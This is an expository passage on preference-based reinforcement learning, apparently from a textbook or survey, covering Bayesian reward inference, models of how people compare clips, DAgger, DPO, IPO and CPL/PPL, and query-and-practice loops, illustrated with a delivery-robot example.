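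When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the learner can use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample weights that are plausible given the expert's answers. It repeatedly proposes a small random change to the weights. It accepts the change if the new weights fit the answers better, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on how much worse the fit is. After many steps, the weights it has visited form a fair sample of the plausible ones. Wirth and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation even for small models. Someone also has to choose the features first.

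A *Gaussian process* treats the reward as an unknown function, with no fixed list of weights, and assumes that similar situations have similar rewards. Each answer narrows the range of plausible rewards near the clips that the expert saw but leaves it wide elsewhere. The main calculation grows with the cube of the number of answers, so doubling the answers takes about eight times the computation. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) ran into this limit in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* when they searched for the minimum of a mathematical test function using only comparisons. With two variables, the Gaussian process completed about 850 queries in ten hours. With ten variables, it ran out of memory after 650, while their neural-network method completed all 4,000.

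With neural networks, the most popular approach is an *ensemble*. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks, each on its own random resample of the answers, and took disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This is simple, but training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, and gives only five samples of what the true reward function might be. Dropout can imitate an ensemble with one network by switching off different random parts of it for each prediction. Researchers dispute how well the spread of those predictions reflects real uncertainty.

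Cercola and colleagues used a *Laplace approximation*. They trained one network in the usual way and then measured how sharply the loss rises as its parameters move away from the best fit. The steeper the rise in a given direction, the more tightly the answers constrain the parameters in that direction. The method represents the remaining uncertainty as a normal distribution around the best fit. This requires a table with one entry for every pair of parameters, which would mean roughly 5 quadrillion entries for a model with 70 million parameters, about the size they used in their language experiments. They therefore applied the method only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters and needs about 260,000 entries. As a result, the learner treats everything in the earlier layers as certain.

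### Filtering in a small subspace

These neural-network methods normally retrain on all the answers whenever a new one arrives. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which avoids this. It relies on the observation that a network usually has far more parameters than a task requires, so a good solution can often be found by changing the parameters along only a few directions.

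The method first trains the network briefly on eight answers and saves 200 of the intermediate parameter settings. From these it extracts the main directions in which the parameters moved. It then describes any reward network by a short list of coordinates z:

$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the last setting from the warm-up and A contains the directions. In the main experiments z has 200 entries. The learner keeps a best guess for z and a 200-by-200 table of its uncertainty, and it updates both with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.

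The robot example, with its single unknown c, shows how an update works. Suppose the current estimate of c is 2, with variance 4, and the filter assigns each answer a noise variance of 0.25. The filter predicts that the manager will choose B with probability 0.5. The manager chooses B, so the prediction error is 0.5. Near c = 2, raising c by 1 raises the predicted probability by about 0.25. This slope and the two variances give a gain of 2, so the filter raises the estimate by 2 × 0.5 to 3 and cuts its variance to 2. It can then discard the answer. When the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1, the gain is close to zero and the answer barely changes the estimate.

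Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, handling a pen and navigating mazes, with 60 queries per task after the warm-up. A program answered the queries and got roughly 5–15% wrong. PreferenceEKF learned to predict held-out answers significantly faster than an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation. It did about as well as sampling over the last layer only (p = 0.064), but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. The ensemble was about five times slower than PreferenceEKF. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that the timing comparison favoured their method, because the others retrained on all the answers each time. Their Laplace baseline also covered the whole network, so the results don't show how a last-layer version, which needs less computation, would have done.

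PreferenceEKF mainly improves speed and the prediction of answers. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods performed similarly, either matching or falling slightly below training on the true reward. On one walking task, PreferenceEKF's predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies best on one standard measure and second best, after the ensemble, on another. Choosing queries by their expected information did not significantly improve PreferenceEKF over random queries, but it clearly helped the ensemble.

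PreferenceEKF is also sensitive to its noise settings, and it represents the learner's beliefs as a distribution with a single peak, which suits one expert better than many people with conflicting preferences. None of the methods predicted the answers of many human annotators well. PreferenceEKF seems the best choice among these methods for a simulated robot with one expert and a small network. Nobody has yet shown that it works for reward models the size of a large language model.

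### What people judge when they compare clips

Every method so far assumes that the expert compares the sums of the rewards inside the two clips. Knox and colleagues, who call this sum the *partial return*, argue that people also consider where a clip leads. Suppose again that the robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it delivers. In one two-step clip it moves towards the destination, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that the expert is equally likely to choose either, but most people would surely choose the first.

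Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret* instead. If chance plays no part in what happens, a clip's shortfall from the best possible behaviour is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where V\*(s) is the highest return that anyone could still obtain from state s. The clip that moves towards the destination has a regret of 0. The other wastes two steps and needs two more to make up for them, so its regret is 4. Putting minus the regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the return gives the first clip a probability of 0.98. Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited answers of this kind, a learner can always recover the best policies. Adding a constant to each step's reward no longer goes unnoticed, because it changes which behaviour is best and therefore which clips have low regret.

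To test which model describes people better, they taught online workers a delivery game on a grid, with rewards presented as dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out comparisons better, with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start. The regret model also led to a near-optimal policy more often when the learner had about 18 to 90 comparisons, but both models always did with about 180 or more.

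This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, but weaker evidence for regret in particular. A loss of 0.57 means the regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return, so neither predicts individual answers well. The instructions were also to maximise the vehicle's financial outcome over the whole task, which may have encouraged people to think ahead. The game involved no chance, so the answers can't be used to tell whether people were judging a decision or its result. If the robot speeds round a blind corner and happens to meet nobody, only someone judging the decision would mark it down.

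A small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also found that people don't simply add up reward. Five volunteers compared clips, each with its return displayed above it. In some kinds of comparison, most chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against partial return, but volunteers who disliked clumsy movement weren't necessarily judging regret.

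Regret also asks a lot of the expert, who must recognise the best behaviour in order to see how far a clip falls short of it. Marklund and Van Roy offer an alternative in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). In their model, the expert adds the rewards in the clip to the reward that the expert *expects* to follow, even if that expectation is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes the resulting probability as

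$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) + V(s_{\text{end}}^A) - R(B) - V(s_{\text{end}}^B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and V is the expected future reward. If the office manager wrongly believes that the lift is broken, a clip that ends at the lift will look bad even if the robot drove perfectly. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner can still work out the expert's goals whatever the expert believes. *SP3O* (2026) also seeks a middle way, with a model that takes future value into account but assumes less knowledge of how the environment works than regret does.

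The same question comes up with language models that reason in steps. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished solution by where it seems to be heading, so they may prefer one that has earned no reward yet but looks promising. A complete reply to a single prompt counts as one step, and Knox's group has shown that in this case either model of preference leads to the same standard training method. The choice between them matters more for long conversations and for agents that take many steps.

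Designers can avoid much of the dispute between the partial-return and regret models by showing complete runs, but these take longer to watch. The two models predict the same answers if both runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete runs for this reason, because its simulated experts would judge partial runs in a way that people do not.

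Another option is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge clips by either partial return or regret. Showing people the relevant value for each clip worked well, but this isn't possible in practice because both values depend on the unknown reward. Training people to follow one of the models also worked well, but for one model the training brought no improvement on a new task, possibly because the session was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question takes almost no extra work, but it had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

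In a 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues explain how the standard method, which assumes that people judge by partial return, could have worked so well even if they judge by regret. In that case, the learner fits the *optimal advantage* instead of a reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other, by the amount of return that the action loses. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still learns the best policy, and learns it easily, because every mistake immediately gets a negative reward.

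That result holds only if the numbers are exact. Suppose the fitted function gives the best action in some corridor +0.1 instead of 0. If the robot can drive in a circle there and collect 0.1 at every step, it will circle instead of delivering the parcel. Knox and colleagues recommend a simpler method, in which the robot takes the action with the highest fitted number in each state. This requires no reinforcement learning, and the robot gains nothing by circling because it no longer maximizes a sum of rewards.

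## Learning a policy directly from the answers

A robot that simply takes the action with the highest fitted number hardly needs a reward function. The learner can instead describe the policy itself by a set of parameters and look for the parameters that best fit the expert's answers. This requires a rule for predicting an answer from a policy. With a reward function, every clip has a return, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts the answer from those returns. A policy doesn't give clips returns, so the rule needs another quantity in their place.

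### A hidden target policy

Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like what that policy would have done from the same starting state. The learner's task is to find the target's parameters, θ. The model has three parts. The dissimilarity of two trajectories is the sum, over their steps, of the distances between their states and between their actions:

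$$f(\tau, \tau') = \sum_t \big(\lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert\big)$$

The distance from a clip to a policy, d(τ, θ), is the average dissimilarity between the clip and the trajectories that the policy would produce from the clip's first state. The answer then follows a probit curve:

$$P(A \succ B \mid \theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(B, \theta) - d(A, \theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert errs on close calls.

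Suppose the delivery robot's policy is a single number, the distance it keeps from the left-hand wall, and that σ is 2. Over ten steps, the robot stays 0.5 metres from the wall in clip A and 1.2 metres from it in clip B. If the office manager's target is 1 metre, the differences from the target add up to 5 metres for A and 2 for B, so the manager picks B with probability Φ(1.5), or 0.93. If the target is 0.8 metres, the totals are 3 and 4, and the probability is 0.31. A vote for B therefore roughly triples the odds that the target is 1 metre rather than 0.8.

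The learner starts from a normal prior that favours small parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule. Wilson and colleagues sample from the resulting distribution with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that uses the distribution's slope to move towards plausible policies. When the questions end, the learner keeps the most probable policy in its sample.

The method needs a simulator because, to find the slope, the learner estimates how d changes with θ by running each candidate policy many times from the first state of every clip. Someone also has to specify which starting states are worth asking about. In a bicycle-balancing task, for example, most positions lead to a fall whatever the rider does, so clips that start there provide almost no information about the policy. Wilson and colleagues drew only starting positions close to balanced.

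The learner recovered the target policy on all four test problems, which had between 12 and 100 parameters. But the expert was a program that held a hand-designed target policy and answered using the same distance rule that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when the answer model is right, but not that people judge clips this way.

The distance measure is the weakest part. Wirth and colleagues point out that a meaningful one is hard to define in many domains and requires a lot of knowledge of the task, particularly when states have many dimensions or aren't numeric. Even for the delivery robot, recording positions in centimetres instead of metres would give a gap from the wall a hundred times as much weight relative to a difference in steering angle. A clip would also count as nearly perfect by this measure if the robot followed the target route but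 passed 10 centimetres too close to a visitor and hit their ankle.

### Ranking whole policies

The learner can avoid using the distance by comparing policies through the runs they produce. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) combines such comparisons with an evolution strategy, a search method that draws a batch of parameter settings, keeps the best few and draws the next batch near them. An evolution strategy uses only the order of its candidates, so an expert's preferences can replace numerical scores.

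Busa-Fekete and colleagues count policy X as better than policy Y if a run of X is more likely to beat a run of Y than to lose to it. Under this definition, preferences between policies can form a cycle even when the expert is consistent. Suppose the manager always prefers the run with more parcels delivered. In a morning, policy X delivers 2, 4 or 9 parcels, Y delivers 1, 6 or 8, and Z delivers 3, 5 or 7, with each policy's three outcomes equally likely. X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairings, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five, so there is no best policy. All three average 5 parcels, so a method based on expected return would rate them equal. To avoid such cycles, they rank each policy by the number of others it beats.

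Their racing algorithm decides how many runs to collect. After each new run it updates the winning rate for every pair of policies, with a margin of error, and it stops sampling a pair once the margin excludes one half. To pick the best few of K policies with probability at least 1 − δ, policy i needs at most

$$n_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{4\Delta_i^2} \log \frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

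runs, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between one half and its winning rate in its closest match-up, and $n_{\max}$ is a cap on the runs per policy. With ten policies, a cap of 300 and a 5% chance of error, a policy whose closest match-up is 75 to 25 needs 56 runs. At 65 to 35 it needs 156, and for match-ups as even as the ones in the parcel example it would need more than a thousand.

Those figures count runs, and the number of answers needed is much larger. The winning rate compares every run of one policy with every run of the other, so 56 runs of each make 3,136 pairs. That is too many for a person to judge, though a fixed rule can do it. The answers also apply only to policies in the batch, so each new generation needs a new set. Wirth and colleagues identify this as a drawback of not using a distance function.

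### Ranking actions by what follows them

To compare actions, the expert would normally have to foresee where each one leads. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using *roll-outs*, which are trial runs from a chosen state. Starting at a junction, the robot turns left in some runs and drives straight on in others, then follows its current policy. The action whose runs turn out better is preferred at that junction.

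The learner repeats this at a sample of states and trains one small classifier for each pair of actions, such as left against straight. In a new state, each classifier votes for one of its two actions, and the policy takes the action with the most votes. The next round of roll-outs uses this new policy.

An older method, approximate policy iteration, used the same roll-outs but learned from a state only if one action was clearly better than all the others. Such states become rare as the number of actions grows. On a pole-balancing task with nine actions, the older method could use 27% of the sampled states, whereas pairwise preferences gave some information in 78%. As Fürnkranz and colleagues added actions, the older method's success rate fell, while the pairwise method's stayed about the same.

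Each preference holds only for the policy that completed the roll-outs. If the robot can't yet get through the lift doors, turning left towards the lift looks like a mistake. Once it has learned to use the lift, left may be the better choice, which would make the old answer wrong. The learner therefore has to collect new preferences each time the policy improves.

All of these answers were computed rather than given by a person. In the pole-balancing task and a similar driving task, a known reward determined which action was better, using up to 200 roll-outs for each action at up to 200 states. In a simulation of cancer treatment, a rule compared the outcomes, ranking survival above death and keeping toxicity and tumour size as separate criteria. The designers therefore avoided the awkward choice of a numerical reward for a patient's death, which earlier work on the same simulation had set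 at −60. These experiments do not show whether a human expert could answer anywhere near this many questions.

### Asking for the action itself

If an expert can name the right action, the obvious way to learn from them is *behaviour cloning*, which means recording the expert at work and training a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. When the policy makes a mistake, it reaches states that are not in the training data, and there it makes more mistakes.

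Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose to ask the expert about the states that the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
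3. The expert names the right action for each of those states.
4. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the learner keeps whichever of its policies does best on a validation test.

In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions in step 2 to avoid wasting questions on states that a poor first policy would reach but a better one never would. Ross and colleagues found that letting the policy take every action after the first round often worked best.

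The classical bounds compare the two approaches. Let T be the number of steps and J the expected total cost, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the *expert* visits, then

$$J(\text{cloned}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

For DAgger, let $\varepsilon_N$ be the error that the best single policy could achieve over all the states visited in N rounds, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. After roughly uT rounds, the sequence contains a policy with

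$$J(\text{DAgger}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u T \varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

With an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, the first bound allows 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. If the expert can undo any mistake immediately, u is about 1, and the second bound allows on the order of 1 extra mistake.

The difference comes from whether the robot recovers from its mistakes. Suppose that, in a 100-step task, it errs at 1% of steps while it is on the expert's route. It makes about 37 mistakes on average if it gets every step wrong after leaving the route, compared with 1 if it returns to the route at once.

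DAgger's guarantee comes from an argument in online learning. In each round the learner picks the policy that would have done best on all the data so far, and under suitable conditions the average error of these policies approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Because each policy's error is measured in the states that policy visits, at least one policy in the sequence must do well in the states it visits itself.

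The guarantee can lose its advantage when a mistake can't be undone, as when the robot rolls down a staircase, because u can then be as large as T. The two error rates are also different quantities, and the loop's may be higher because one policy has to match the expert over the much wider range of states that the loop collects. The bound also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues' general result requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or about 10,000 in the example, which is too many to be practical.

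### How much the loop really gains

For more than a decade the usual conclusion was that cloning's cost grows with the square of the length of the task and DAgger's only in proportion to it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of this gap came from the way people had analysed cloning. They train the cloned policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a low predicted probability for the expert's action, and they assume that the expert follows a fixed rule with no randomness, that the rule is the same at every step, and that it is among the candidates the learner considers. With n demonstrations of H steps each and |Π| candidate policies, the shortfall is then at most of order

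$$\frac{H \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

which grows only in proportion to H, as DAgger's does. They also prove that without further assumptions no method that questions the expert during training can do better, even on easy problems.

This is consistent with the older bound. A policy that errs at 1% of steps can still drift off its route, but Foster and colleagues bound the chance that a whole run contains any mistake at all. The demonstrations would very likely have exposed mistakes spread thinly over most runs. If the mistakes fall in only a few runs, most runs contain no first mistake from which others could follow. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the normalised shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

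If the expert acts partly at random, though, the amount of data cloning needs can again grow with the square of the task's length. The loop can also help when the right policy changes from step to step. Foster and colleagues accept that it probably has practical benefits that current theory is too coarse to capture.

One recent robot experiment found a large benefit from labelling states the learner had visited. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports 66.7% success with labels from states the teacher had visited and 87.8% with labels from states the learner had visited, using 26,373 labelled actions and the same amount of training in each case. With 111,555 labels, success was 78.8% using teacher states and 90.7% after three rounds of DAgger. The first round brought most of the gain. The experiment may disagree with the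 theory because the theory assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and a robot's network often can't.

The loop also burdens the expert more than the bounds suggest. *ASkDAgger* (2025) notes that DAgger needs continuous input from the teacher and lets a half-trained policy control the machine. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between policy and expert makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for people to give good corrections. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two remedies. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over when the policy struggles. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help only in states that look unfamiliar or where it seems likely to fail.

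None of this helps an office manager who can recognise good driving but couldn't say what voltage each wheel needs. The learner has to learn a policy from such an expert's comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation

For language models, Rafailov and colleagues found a short route, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. It starts from the goal that a query-plus-RL method would pursue after fitting a reward model r. The new policy π should write replies y to a prompt x that score highly, without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training:

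$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The *KL divergence* is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's replies. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, and λ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

**Solve for the best policy.** Both terms are averages over the same replies, so they fit under one logarithm. The objective then equals a constant minus λ times the KL divergence between π and

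$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add to 1. A KL divergence is smallest when its two policies coincide, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. Nobody can compute it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply.

**Turn the formula round.** Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

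**Substitute into the Bradley–Terry model.** The model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Replacing $\pi_r$ by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves a cross-entropy loss that contains no reward model:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_i|x_i)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l_i|x_i)}\right)$$

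Here $w_i$ is the reply the expert preferred, $l_i$ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function. Ordinary gradient descent can minimise this loss on stored answers.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, people prefer A to B 82% of the time, and λ is 1. A's reward is then 1.5 higher than B's. If the reference model writes each reply half the time, DPO's best policy writes A 82% of the time. If the reference model writes A only 20% of the time, the best policy writes it 53% of the time, because the KL term penalizes moving away from the reference model.

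Hu and colleagues criticise what DPO does when the reference is already ideal, which for them means that it reproduces the spread of human preferences. Suppose the reference writes A 82% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. When the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%, so the loss can still fall. The best policy in this example writes A about 95% of the time. Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that DPO and a broad family of similar losses can't improve a model on prompts it handles badly without making it worse on prompts it handles ideally. Someone who only wants the more popular reply would welcome the 95%. Reinforcement learning on a perfectly fitted reward model has the same best policy, so the effect isn't peculiar to DPO.

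A more practical problem is that DPO can overfit just as a reward model can: after a single vote for A, the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one,

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(l|x)}{\pi_\theta(l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|x)} - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2$$

which is lowest at a finite gap. With λ = 0.25 and a reference that writes both replies equally often, one vote for A leads to a policy that writes it 88% of the time.

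### The same idea for clips with many steps

Unlike a language model answering one prompt, a robot takes many actions, and its surroundings can respond unpredictably. *Contrastive preference learning* (CPL), from Hejna and colleagues, adapts the trick to this setting by assuming that people judge clips by the optimal advantage.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, explain the link. Suppose the agent also earns a small bonus, of weight α, for keeping its choice of actions varied. The best policy then satisfies

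$$\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where the right-hand side is the optimal advantage: the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of the state. The learner can therefore put log-probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{t \in A} \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \alpha \sum_{t \in B} \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)$$

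With α = 1, the prediction depends on the product of the policy's action probabilities in each clip. If the policy would take the two actions in clip A with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and those in clip B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.25 and 0.05. The predicted chance that the expert prefers A is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 0.83. Training raises the probability of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected ones. The learner needs only the states and actions in the clips, not a simulator or a measure of distance between trajectories.

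The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so training can lower the probability of the actions in both clips as long as it lowers the probability of the rejected clip's actions more. The probability then moves to actions that no clip contains. Hejna and colleagues reduce this drift by giving the rejected clip less weight.

Cho and colleagues found another flaw in CPL. It scores each clip as if the best policy had produced it. Suppose an early version of the robot takes the correct corridor but then drives hesitantly, while a later version takes a longer corridor and drives well. The manager prefers the second clip. If the learner doesn't account for the clips coming from different policies, it may attribute the first clip's loss to the corridor, or the hesitant driving to bad luck.

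Their method, *policy-labelled preference learning* (PPL), stores with each clip the policy that produced it. It replaces the optimal advantage with the regret of that policy, and they prove that

$$-\text{regret}(s,a) = \alpha\big(\log \pi^*(a|s) - \bar{D}(\pi_b \,\|\, \pi^*;\, s,a)\big)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the clip and $\bar{D}$ adds up how far its choices will differ from the best policy's in the states that follow. In the example, the dithering explains the first clip's poor showing, and the corridor keeps its good name. Computing $\bar{D}$ exactly would require new runs from every step, so in practice the learner looks only a few steps ahead within the stored clip. With no look-ahead, PPL becomes CPL.

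Cho and colleagues tested PPL and CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, each with four sets of stored clips. PPL had the higher average success rate in 22 of the 24 cases and trailed by about one percentage point in the other two. On a bin-picking task with few comparisons and clips from policies of mixed quality, PPL succeeded 83.8% of the time, against 18.0% for CPL. However, the simulated expert judged clips by estimated regret, which PPL assumes and CPL only approximates.

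In the same results, a policy that merely copied the preferred clips and ignored the rejected ones had a higher average success rate than CPL in 21 of the 24 cases. Cho and colleagues say their answers may have been noisier than those in CPL's original tests, so CPL may do better elsewhere. Still, anyone who tries a query-only method would do well to run this simple comparison first.

### Fixed and refreshed queries

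All these methods can learn from a stored batch of answers, but some get little from one.

| Method | With fixed queries | With refreshed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden target policy | Fits any stored answers, given a simulator | Samples plausible policies and asks about their clips |
| Policy ranking | Picks the best of the policies already compared | Needs new answers for every generation |
| Action preferences from roll-outs | Improves the current policy once | Repeats the roll-outs after each improvement |
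| Named actions | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
| DPO | Trains on stored pairs of replies | The current model writes new pairs for the expert to compare |
| CPL and PPL | Train on stored clips | The current policy produces new clips |

PPL benefits from refreshed queries because the policy that produced each new clip is known exactly. With old data, that policy may be unknown, and Cho and colleagues then treat each clip as if it came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This did little harm when all the clips came from similar policies but much more when the policies varied. With refreshed queries, they could also drop the reduced weight on rejected clips, because new clips kept covering the actions that the policy had started to favour. But learning became quite sensitive to which pairs the expert was asked to compare.

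### Scoring new behaviour without asking

According to Wirth and colleagues, the main advantage of a fitted reward function is that it can evaluate new trajectories without another question to the expert. With an estimate of c, the delivery robot can try a thousand routes overnight and score every one. Policy ranking lacks this advantage, because a new policy has no rank until the expert has compared its runs. The disadvantage of a reward function is that its errors carry over into the scores.

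It is less obvious what is lost with DPO, because $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an *implicit reward* that scores any reply, including one that nobody has compared. But reinforcement learning on this reward, with the same reference and the same λ, would lead back to $\pi_\theta$. The reward can rank replies from other sources, but the policy that produced it would learn nothing further from it.

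A policy also captures the expert's wishes only for the surroundings in which the expert expressed them. Suppose builders close the main corridor. One point per metre and a penalty of c per bump still describe what the manager wants, and the robot can use them to practise a new route. A fitted policy contains only what to do at each junction of the old layout, so the robot has to ask the manager again wherever those actions no longer work.

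## Running reinforcement learning between queries

With a fitted reward function, the delivery robot can practise a way round the closed corridor overnight. By the next morning it drives differently, and the office manager has never judged anything like its new behaviour. The usual remedy is to alternate questions with practice:

```text
start with a policy π, an empty list of answers D and an empty store of experience B
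collect some first behaviour and put it in B

repeat until the expert has answered enough questions:
    pick M pairs of clips from B
    ask the expert which clip in each pair is better, and add the answers to D
    fit the reward model r to D
    recompute the reward of every step in B with the new r
    repeat N times:
        take a step with π and add it to B
        change π to raise its expected return under r

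keep training π on the final r, then return π
```

A learner that uses only fresh experience can skip the line that recomputes old rewards.

In the first round, the robot wanders at walking pace and rarely hits anything. The manager's answers mostly favour distance, and the estimate of c, the penalty for a bump, stays near its starting guess of 0.5. Under that guess, a 4-metre dash with one bump earns 3.5 and a careful 2-metre crawl earns 2, so practice makes the robot fast and careless. The clips in the second round therefore contain bumps, and the manager can correct the speeding without anyone having predicted it. The manager votes against the clips with bumps, the estimate of c rises above 2, and the next bout of practice slows the robot down.

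### Evolutionary search and a couple of dozen rankings

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues used such a loop to get a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors through a maze. Its policy was a neural network with 121 weights. A tiny change in the weights can make a robot turn the other way at an obstacle, so the weights predict poorly how an expert will rank the behaviour. The team grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into fewer than 1,000 typical situations and described each run by the fraction of time spent in each. They estimated a policy's quality as a weighted sum of these fractions, fitted to the rankings with a ranking SVM. An estimate based on the network's weights brought no improvement over having the expert judge every candidate.

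Between questions, an evolution strategy searched for a better policy by making seven random variants of the current best policy, running each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. It repeated this ten times before showing the result to the expert. A candidate's score was its estimated quality plus a bonus for visiting situations that earlier demonstrations had not reached. Without the bonus, exploring would not have raised the score, because a situation that no ranked run contains has a weight of zero.

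The robot reached the end of the maze after demonstrating 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the expert judged every candidate. On a second task, in which two robots explored an arena while staying close together, the number of demonstrations fell about tenfold. The method saves the expert's time but requires more trial runs from the robot. With 70 trial runs between questions, 39 questions add up to about 2,700 runs, which is easy in simulation but slow on a real machine.

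The 2012 version, APRIL, replaced the bonus with a rule that estimates how useful each demonstration would be. Akrour and colleagues compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. They tested both methods on getting an underpowered car up a hill and on setting drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment. Inverse reinforcement learning solved these tasks in about seven and two rounds, respectively, but it started from a good demonstration. APRIL, which got one bit of information from each ranking, caught up after about 15 rankings on both tasks. An evolution strategy without a learned estimate had not caught up when the experiments ended.

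These results came from programs that ranked runs by a fixed rule. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) also tested a real robot, the 58-centimetre humanoid Nao, on tasks such as raising a hand. The robot first made 1,000 random moves, from which the learner estimated how each action changes the state. The robot then reached the target after 10 comparisons when there were 13 possible states, and after 24 when there were 20.

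The same work shows that slow learning and user errors can make each other worse. On a small grid, a simulated user was more likely to err when two demonstrations were close in quality. When the learner underestimated the user's reliability, it learned more slowly and kept showing mediocre behaviour. Mediocre runs are harder to tell apart, so the user made more errors, which slowed the learning further. Good early demonstrations had the opposite effect.

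### Reinforcement learning without a model of the environment

Several early methods needed a simulator or an estimate of how the environment responds to each action. The 2011 maze method did not, but it could learn only by running one complete policy after another. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) put an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the query loop, so every recorded step could contribute to the next policy.

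In each round, the learner fits a reward function to the preferences so far and uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step. From these rewards, it estimates the value of each action in each situation. It then moves the policy towards the better actions, up to a fixed limit, and runs the new policy ten times. Finally, it asks the expert for one comparison between a promising new run and the best earlier one.

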